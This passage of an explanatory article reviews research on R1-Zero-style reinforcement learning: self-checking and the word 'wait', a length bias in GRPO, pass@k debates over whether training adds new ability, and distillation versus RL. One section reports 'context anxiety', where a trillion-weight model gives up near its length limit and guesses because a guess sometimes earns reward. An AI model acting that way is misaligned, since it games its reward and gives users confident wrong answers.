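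*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by largely the same team, fills that gap. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3-Base and several smaller base models 500 MATH questions. They sampled eight answers per question at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. For DeepSeek-V3-Base, they used R1-Zero's template.

They looked for self-reflection by searching the answers for 15 expressions, such as "recheck" and "think again", and by having the model GPT-4o-mini read the answers. Each method can catch mistakes that the other makes. An answer that tries one number after another may contain "increase *k* and check again", which matches the list but is just part of the procedure. GPT-4o-mini once wrongly labeled a plain search through multiples of 4 as self-reflection.

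DeepSeek-V3-Base produced what the researchers call "a decent amount" of self-reflection, though it had not been trained with rewards for correct answers. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote "Aha!" before applying an identity. These passages read like web forum posts, and the model probably picked up the style from forums.

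Model families also differed in the expressions they used most. The Qwen models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which the DeepSeek models never did, while Llama tended to write "think again". The researchers suspect that differences in pretraining data explain this.

In the study, the base model already reflected on some questions, and R1-Zero did so more often on the same questions. Reinforcement learning therefore did not create the behaviour, though it may have greatly strengthened it. The study provides little evidence of how often the base model used "wait", because the researchers left the word off their keyword list after finding too many false matches.

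### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes that R1-Zero's answers grew longer because of a bias in the arithmetic of GRPO. Many readers took the growing length as another sign that the model was learning to reflect.

In a common version of GRPO, the objective divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. An answer with advantage A and length L therefore pushes the probability of each of its tokens up or down in proportion to A/L. Suppose again that 4 of 16 answers are right, so that a right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58:

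| Answer | Length in tokens | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 | +0.0035 |
| Right, long | 5,000 | +0.00035 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | −0.0012 |
| Wrong, long | 5,000 | −0.00012 |

If both answers are right, the short one gets more encouragement per token, which favours brevity. But if both are wrong, the long one gets only a tenth of the discouragement per token, so a model that keeps failing at a question can reduce the penalty by writing longer answers, whether or not the extra text contains any reasoning.

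The researchers say GRPO has a second bias because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives very hard and very easy questions extra weight in training.

The researchers removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. Under both, answers got longer as rewards rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the rise in rewards had slowed. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. The researchers also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it.

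It is less clear that the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* treats each answer as a whole and has no division by length, although DeepSeek's training code may have differed from it. The lengths that the researchers measured don't show the expected pattern either:

| Average length in characters | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
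|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Right and wrong answers both became about eight times as long, whereas wrong answers should have grown faster if the bias had been the main cause. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after training. The comparison is rough because it excludes answers that hit the length limit, and because the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are presumably harder.

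A later experiment found the opposite effect. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero-RL to a model with 104 billion weights and to one with a trillion. On the smaller model, answers grew longer without the division by length and stayed about the same length with it. The models and the rest of the training recipe differed from those in the earlier experiment, so the direction of the effect probably depends on such details.

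Answer length is nevertheless poor evidence of checking, because both studies show that a technical choice in the objective can change it without a matching change in reasoning. Tang and colleagues also found that answers kept growing on easy questions that their model already got right on the first attempt. When they doubled the maximum length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, answers became nearly twice as long for a marginal gain in reward.

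### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues counted how often "wait" appeared per 1,000 tokens across 120 models, using problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one occurrence in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

Eighteen of the models came from zero-RL runs on nine base models that lacked the word "wait" by this standard. The base models were from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. One of those 17 produced Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place.

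| Model | Training step | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's answers | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
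| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The exception is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, whose base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the word appeared about once in 3,400 tokens, mostly in real corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues suggest that the habit was latent in the base model, since Alibaba had enriched part of its pretraining with reasoning and synthetic data. A latent habit may be necessary, but it evidently isn't enough. The same recipe left a larger Qwen3 model just below the threshold, and when the researchers trained the 4B model themselves, the word became more frequent only briefly.

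Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training data. The Allen Institute for AI released copies of OLMo-3 from every stage of its training, making it possible to check when the word became common. It appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of the main pretraining stage and 4.03 times after mid-training on data that included reasoning traces. Human annotators judged only 2 of 27 occurrences from the earlier stage to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from the later one. Developers also fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that lacked the word, and 13 adopted it. The remaining model began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

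These comparisons are observational, since mid-training changed much more than how often the training data contained "wait". They show at which stage of training models started using the word, but not which documents caused it.

If a base model already uses the word, reinforcement learning can make it more frequent. During OLMo-3's released zero-RL run, the rate rose from about 5 to 17 per 1,000 tokens, then fell to about 12. The rate also rose in MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with GRPO and no KL penalty, the rate after 400 steps was 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the released run.

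Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", and the model then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit a length limit and received no reward, so GRPO might have been discouraging long answers in general. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a much higher limit, and the word still almost disappeared.

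The reward strengthens whatever tends to accompany correct answers under a given training recipe, so it does not always reinforce "wait". In this model, the word had perhaps contributed little to the reasoning.

### What the word signals

If a model writes "wait" more often, it may be catching more mistakes or just using the word more freely. Kou and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3 by giving it the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error inserted. The model continued both, and the researchers recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences.

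The hit rate, H, is how often the marker follows an error. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often it follows correct steps. Two standard measures from the study of human perception combine them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates wrong steps from right ones, and it is zero if both rates are equal. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall tendency to write the marker, and a lower value means a stronger tendency.

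| "Wait" in OLMo-3 | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an inserted error (H) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| Follows correct steps (F) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.46 | 0.01 |

For the trained model, z(H) is about 0.63 and z(F) is about −0.66, so sensitivity, the difference between them, is 1.29. Before the experiment, Kou and colleagues predicted that the word would become less associated with errors as it became more common. Instead, the trained model was better at telling wrong steps from right ones, and it also flagged steps more readily. Reinforcement learning changed both measures much less when OLMo-3 had already gone through fine-tuning and preference training.

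If one step in 20 contains an error, most uses of "wait" would still be false alarms. At these rates, about 11% of the base model's uses and about 13% of the trained model's would follow a mistake.

The model also used "wait" differently after training. On one problem that both versions solved with answers of similar length, the word appeared 10 times before training and 36 times after. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the trained model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already right.

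### Checking without the word

After zero-RL, Mistral-Small-24B almost never wrote "wait", but it had started to check its work. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained this model and nine other base models on about 8,000 school and competition problems each, rewarding only correct answers. They used GPT-4o to identify four behaviours in the answers: verifying a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working through cases.

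In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose during training from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%. In one example after training, the model substitutes a solution into the original expression, finds that it fails and continues with "let's try another possibility". Kou and colleagues found "wait" seven times in 1.5 million tokens from the same trained model, and the few genuine uses all came after the final answer. The two teams used different test problems, but the gap is so large that counting "wait" would clearly have missed most of the checking.

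The other models started from different places and changed in different ways:

- Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already showed these behaviours often, and training changed them little, even though answers got longer.
- The smallest Qwen models mainly learned to set subgoals, four to five times as often as before.
- In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and working through cases became three to four times as common.
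- Mistral-7B, an older and weaker model, showed no such growth. Its answers got longer because they filled up with gibberish in several languages.

Zeng and colleagues describe the change in Mistral-Small-24B as reflection emerging "from scratch". This is the best evidence in any of these studies that reinforcement learning invented the habit. But a rate of "nearly 0%" could still include rare examples for the reward to amplify, and the base model had certainly been trained on text in which people check their work.

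The result also depends on GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge. Kou and colleagues compared two other models' labels with human labels on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. By the human labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during zero-RL. One model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other's roughly matched the human labels. The inaccurate model was small, with seven billion weights, so GPT-4o is probably more reliable. An error large enough to create a rise from nearly 0% to 50% therefore seems unlikely.

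The habits a model starts with also affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama under identical reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked, which Llama rarely did. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with correct ones, so the benefit came from the habits rather than the solutions.

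This seems to clash with another experiment in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short, polished solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model started off more accurate, but it later checked its work less and ended up less accurate than the model without fine-tuning. More fine-tuning made this worse.

The content of the examples probably explains the difference. Gandhi and colleagues' examples showed a solver checking and changing course, which polished solutions leave out. This supports DeepSeek's complaint about human-written answers, but the objection applies only to polished answers, not to all demonstrations.

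### Does checking make the answers better?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested whether R1-Zero itself was more accurate when it reflected. The researchers took the questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

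The researchers conclude only that reflection doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. The comparison wouldn't justify a stronger conclusion, because a model is more likely to recheck its work when something has gone wrong. Similarly, people who see a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't, which doesn't show that doctors are useless. If reflective answers start out with more mistakes and end up equally accurate, the checking may have corrected some of them. The comparison also can't measure any benefit during training, when trying a second approach might have helped the model find solutions for training to reinforce.

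Adding the checking artificially would avoid this problem. Kou and colleagues tried this by inserting "Wait" after correct steps and, for comparison, the neutral "Next". The test was inconclusive because neither of their two methods for detecting revisions was reliable enough.

The median gain of 42.9 points without "wait" shows that a model doesn't need the word to become much more accurate. But some of this gain may have little to do with reasoning, because the starting score depends heavily on the template around the question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* demonstrates this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 MATH problems:

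| Prompt for the base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 50.6% |
| Four solved examples | 61.6% |
| The question alone | 69.0% |

After reinforcement learning with Qwen's template, the model scored 80.0%. That is 29 points above its score with the same template before training, but only 11 above its earlier score with the bare question. The researchers suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, so an unfamiliar template disrupts an ability they already have. In another experiment, the 1.5-billion-weight version, trained on suitable questions, reached an average accuracy of about 40% whichever template it started with. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore comes from learning to handle the template.

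The same caution applies to Kou and colleagues' results. Qwen2.5-32B, the base of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, scored 10.8% with that project's template and 50.4% in the setup used for *SimpleRL-Zoo*. DeepSeek-V3-Base rarely answered a question without a template, which the researchers take as a sign that it was nearly a pure base model.

The injected-error test is better evidence that reinforcement learning improves a model's ability to check itself. After this training, OLMo-3 became more likely to react to both mistakes and correct steps, but the increase was larger for mistakes. However, the test covers only arithmetic errors in one model, and a model that notices an error may still fail to correct it.

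### Self-checking in a trillion-weight model

Tang and colleagues make the strongest recent claim that such behaviour emerges by itself. They report that their trillion-weight model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, spontaneously began to check its own work, number its steps and try several approaches. With the 104-billion-weight model, they had needed a hand-designed reward to encourage verification and clear structure. They conclude that such interventions are unnecessary when the model is large enough.

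Tang and colleagues support their claim that the behaviour is new mainly with example answers. As Kou and colleagues point out, they don't report how often the base model already used the revision marker. A larger base model may have learned more of the habit from its training text. The full training procedure also wasn't pure zero-RL. After the first stage, the researchers had the model shorten its own correct answers, fine-tuned the base model on the shortened answers, and then did more reinforcement learning.

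Some of the examples suggest human sources. The model writes that it "might have a brain fart", a phrase Tang and colleagues attribute to forum discussions in the pretraining data. While checking the volume of liquid in a tank, it writes that it is "looking up similar problems", as a student with a textbook might.

Another behaviour, which the researchers call "context anxiety", shows what the reward can add. Near what seems to be its length limit, the model gives up and guesses. The training setup encourages this because an unfinished answer earns no reward, while a guess sometimes does. Asked to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal, the model gives a human excuse, "the time I've invested", and answers 20 instead of the correct 110.

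Tang and colleagues call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" and write that reinforcement learning can't supply techniques missing from the pretraining data. So by their account, "emergence" means that a behaviour became common without anyone asking for it, and the model could still have learned that behaviour from people.

### Does DeepSeek's curve for "wait" conflict with these findings?

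R1-Zero conflicts with a general rule that zero-RL leaves a rare word rare, since "wait" was nearly absent early in its training and common later. But it doesn't clearly contradict Kou and colleagues' findings, because their results already include one exception to that rule and all their zero-RL runs used much smaller models.

DeepSeek-V3-Base had written "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, so the word did not originate with R1-Zero, and the reward had something to strengthen. Even a very rare word would appear often enough in a run of this size to be reinforced many times. Kou and colleagues measured one "wait" per 434,190 tokens in the base model of their exception. At that rate, the 512 answers in one training step would contain about one "wait" if they averaged 1,000 tokens each, and the run lasted thousands of steps.

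The length of training may explain much of the difference. Kou and colleagues ran their own zero-RL experiments for 400 steps. R1-Zero hardly wrote "wait" at that point either, and if its training had stopped there, it would have been classed with the other 17 runs. R1-Zero's answers could also be far longer, which left more room to reconsider.

The timing of the spike suggests that a higher length limit also contributed. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, soon after the spikes began. Longer answers raise any count of the word that isn't adjusted for length, and the extra space may also have made rechecking more worthwhile, because the model no longer ran out of room. DeepSeek's curve doesn't distinguish these effects from a change in how readily the model used the word.

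Kou and colleagues' findings on inheritance also leave open where the reasoning traces got the word "wait". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned it from R1, and some of R1's first training examples were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had edited. If models keep inheriting "wait" from earlier reasoning models, something must have turned an occasional human expression into a regular feature of machine reasoning. That could plausibly have happened during R1-Zero's training.

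Researchers could test part of this directly, since DeepSeek has published the weights of both DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. They could give both models the same questions in the same template and count how often "wait" appears per 1,000 tokens of output. This would show how rare the word was before reinforcement learning and how much of its rise remains after adjusting for length.

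## Did reinforcement learning add new ability or select among old ones?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at problems its base model could already solve occasionally. In some experiments, it also enables a model to solve problems its base model couldn't, though these are usually only slightly harder. The main studies used much smaller models than R1-Zero, so applying their results to it takes some guesswork.

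### Measuring what a model can solve

Ordinary accuracy is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Researchers in this dispute use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. This is how a weak model can beat a strong one at large k. Take an invented test with two problems:

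| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it also removed a rare success on problem B.

In practice p is unknown, and trying each problem exactly k times gives a noisy result. Researchers therefore sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

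pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer among four, three of the six possible pairs don't include it, so pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed 25% success rate into the first formula would give 43.75%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k.

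### Where base models overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of problems ranging from grade-school exercises to AIME 2024. Like R1-Zero, the trained versions had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

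The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for strong AIME results led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at first, but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The researchers found the same pattern in coding and in problems with images, where training had started from fine-tuned models.

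They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on competition problems and measured both scores along the way:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

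After step 150, training added only about three points to pass@1 on new problems and took more than four points off pass@256.

But the early losses are small, and some results favor the trained model. On MATH-500, it scored 97.2% with 256 attempts after 150 training steps, against 96.2% for the base model. Models trained with five other reinforcement learning algorithms also beat the base model on this test. The researchers' summary that base models "consistently" win when given many attempts therefore fits their main comparisons better than it fits this experiment.

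Yue and colleagues go further and argue that all the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-weight model could solve 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model could solve. The trained model's answers were also about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most typical answers, though the researchers checked this on only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

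Their setup also differed from R1-Zero's. In their own run, the model produced about 460,000 answers in 450 steps, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. They found that sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 improved pass@k at large k, and that adding a KL penalty lowered it a lot. R1-Zero trained with 16 answers per question and a KL penalty of the same strength, though DeepSeek regularly updated the reference model used for the penalty. It is hard to say in which direction these differences would change the result.

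### Were the base models just guessing?

A high pass@k on AIME could reflect luck. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure that counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the trained models in Yue and colleagues' study. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

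The result depends on the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each answer and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. But they counted incomplete reasoning as wrong, and a judge distilled from R1 might rate fully spelled-out reasoning above a terse but valid solution.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such problems on the grade-school set GSM8K, and its reasoning was sound at least once for 24 of them. The same was true for 5 of the 6 AIME 2024 problems they could judge. The samples are small, but base models also overtook trained ones on coding problems, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' success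 on AIME, but it can't explain all of these results.

Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let s be the share of sampled answers with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and b the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group with a reward spread of σ, GRPO's average advantages are

- for sound reasoning, (1 − s)(a − b) / σ
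- for unsound reasoning, −s(a − b) / σ

If s is 30%, a is 90% and b is 20%, these come to about +1.00 and −0.43. Sound reasoning gains on average as long as it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. This partly answers Kambhampati's complaint about learning a process from outcomes alone. It doesn't show that the reasoning is new, because the formula applies only if the model already produces some sound reasoning.

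### Can longer training reach problems the base model never solved?

Researchers at NVIDIA argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Their method, ProRL, continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks, and they reported that it expands what a model can solve. Their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from R1's reasoning traces, so their experiment was not zero-RL.

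In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested it question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

Their results on individual puzzles show how much depends on the number of attempts:

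| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Many attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The starting model solved every dice puzzle when given enough attempts, though four attempts at each would have suggested that it couldn't solve any. Even 8,192 failures in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1 in 2,700.

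A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so training can never add a literally new answer. Whether an ability counts as "new" therefore depends on how many attempts one allows. Going from almost no success to 88% on the graph puzzle is a new ability for a user, but the starting model could also solve it given enough attempts, which suggests that the ability was already there in some form.

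### Why training loses some solutions

The losses are not an unavoidable result of rewarding correct answers. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, relative to the wrong ones. Suppose the model is right 1% of the time and the factor is 100. The new chance of a right answer is

(100 × 0.01) / (100 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 50%

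Every correct answer becomes more likely, so pass@k can't fall at any k. This is pure selection, yet it raises the model's accuracy from nearly zero to 50%.

Real training departs from this ideal because it draws only a few samples. A correct answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 16 samples about 85% of the time, and updates that strengthen other answers can then make it less likely. With 512 samples, it is missing less than 1% of the time. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 512 samples to continue training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. The model's mathematics scores started to rise again, which suggests that the apparent ceiling was at least partly due to limited exploration.

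In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind R1-Zero received.) If a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but can still crowd out other solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, mostly early in training. But it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the overall score fell and hid the gains.

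They then changed the training to concentrate on problems that the model had not yet solved. The results on AIME 2025 were:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After the modified training | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The last column corresponds to 16, 14 and 19 of the 30 problems. On two other hard sets, the modified training only matched the base model at 256 attempts. A problem that a model fails 256 times may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so the newly solved problems may not have been entirely beyond the base model. The study does show that pass@256 can fall while a model makes real gains on some problems.

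Researchers still disagreed in late 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a model trained only on its own samples mainly redistributes probability among answers it can already produce, which helps on easy problems and hurts on borderline ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) holds that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. That claim has exceptions when trained models are compared with their base models. On MATH-500, for example, Chen and colleagues' modified training raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 75.6% and pass@256 from 96.2% to 96.6%.

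*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines a model's internals instead of counting the problems it solves, and concludes that reinforcement learning changes which outputs the model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. This would fit the experiment in which OLMo-3 became more likely to write "wait" after an inserted mistake. The model may already have represented such mistakes before training and only learned to act on them.

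### Can familiar skills combine into a new one?

The weakness of all these studies is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the base models were trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue) avoids this by pretraining its own small models, with 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that each needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. It then applies GRPO with problems of different lengths and counts a solution as correct only if every step is right, which rules out lucky guesses.

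On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' results. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. The model had learned each operation in pretraining, and reinforcement learning taught it to chain more of them together than appeared in any training text.

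If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes 20 steps without a mistake about 0.08% of the time. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, that becomes 36%. The model has only become better at steps it could already do, but it can now often solve whole problems it almost never solved before. Much of the dispute may depend on whether one looks at single steps or whole problems.

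Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the setting of the problems. In pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. If the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the models did not learn to solve longer problems in it through reinforcement learning. With 1%, they succeeded even on the longest problems. They needed some pretraining on simple problems in the second setting, but none on hard ones.

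In a third experiment, they divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. The combination scored 10.8 points higher than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest problems. Devoting most of the computation to mid-training worked best for problems just beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems benefited from more reinforcement learning.

The gains in OLMo-3, a model of realistic size, were split similarly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues found that mid-training and one further stage raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 0.1% to 51.2%, and zero-RL then raised it to about 85%. The 0.1% probably understates what the model knew, since a model that has read few worked solutions may not present its answer in the expected form. Still, by this measure, more of the improvement came from the later pretraining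 data than from zero-RL.

These experiments come closest to answering the question, though short arithmetic problems are much simpler than olympiad mathematics. Reinforcement learning seems able to teach a model new combinations of skills it already has, if the training problems are hard enough to require those combinations but easy enough for the model to solve sometimes. Many of R1-Zero's training questions may well have been in that range, since it improved most on difficult problems.

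### How much information was in the reward?

R1-Zero's 5.3 million right-or-wrong grades carry at most one bit each, or less than 700 kilobytes in total. The actual amount is lower because a predictable grade carries little information. If a model is right 15.6% of the time, a grade carries about 0.62 bits on average. If it is right 2% of the time, a grade carries 0.14 bits, and if it always fails, a grade carries none.

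Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 2.8 million for every graded answer. With a vocabulary of about 128,000, each token can carry up to 17 bits. Most tokens are fairly predictable and carry far less, but even at one bit each they would total nearly two terabytes.

AlphaGo Zero got far more detailed guidance from its 4.9 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, those games produced around a billion positions, each with the game's result and up to 362 target probabilities from the search.

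The comparison limits how many facts R1-Zero could have learned from the reward, but not how much its behaviour could change. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option out of a million. If a base model can either guess quickly or work carefully, very little information can make it work carefully in every subject, which could have a huge effect on its scores.

Computation can also produce knowledge that no teacher supplied. The rules of Go fit on a page, but AlphaGo Zero learned far more than a page's worth of Go. It generated all its detailed training targets by applying its own network and search to those rules. Similarly, R1-Zero's answers could contain lines of reasoning that appear nowhere in its pretraining text, and one bit of reward was enough to reinforce such an answer. The reward carried so little information that R1-Zero probably relied heavily on pretraining, but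 that doesn't establish whether the model learned to do anything new.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation in a smaller model

*DeepSeek-R1* directly compares the two ways of acquiring reasoning, using Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek's researchers trained one model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions. They trained the other only by distillation, which meant imitating about 800,000 examples generated with R1.

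| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | PhD-level science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of R1 | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The 72.6% score shows that a network of this size can hold the skill. Reinforcement learning didn't produce that skill, so the obstacle was probably the search for good reasoning rather than the size of the network. Inconsistency alone doesn't explain the gap, since pooling 64 answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning still gave a worse result than a single answer from the model that scored 72.6%.

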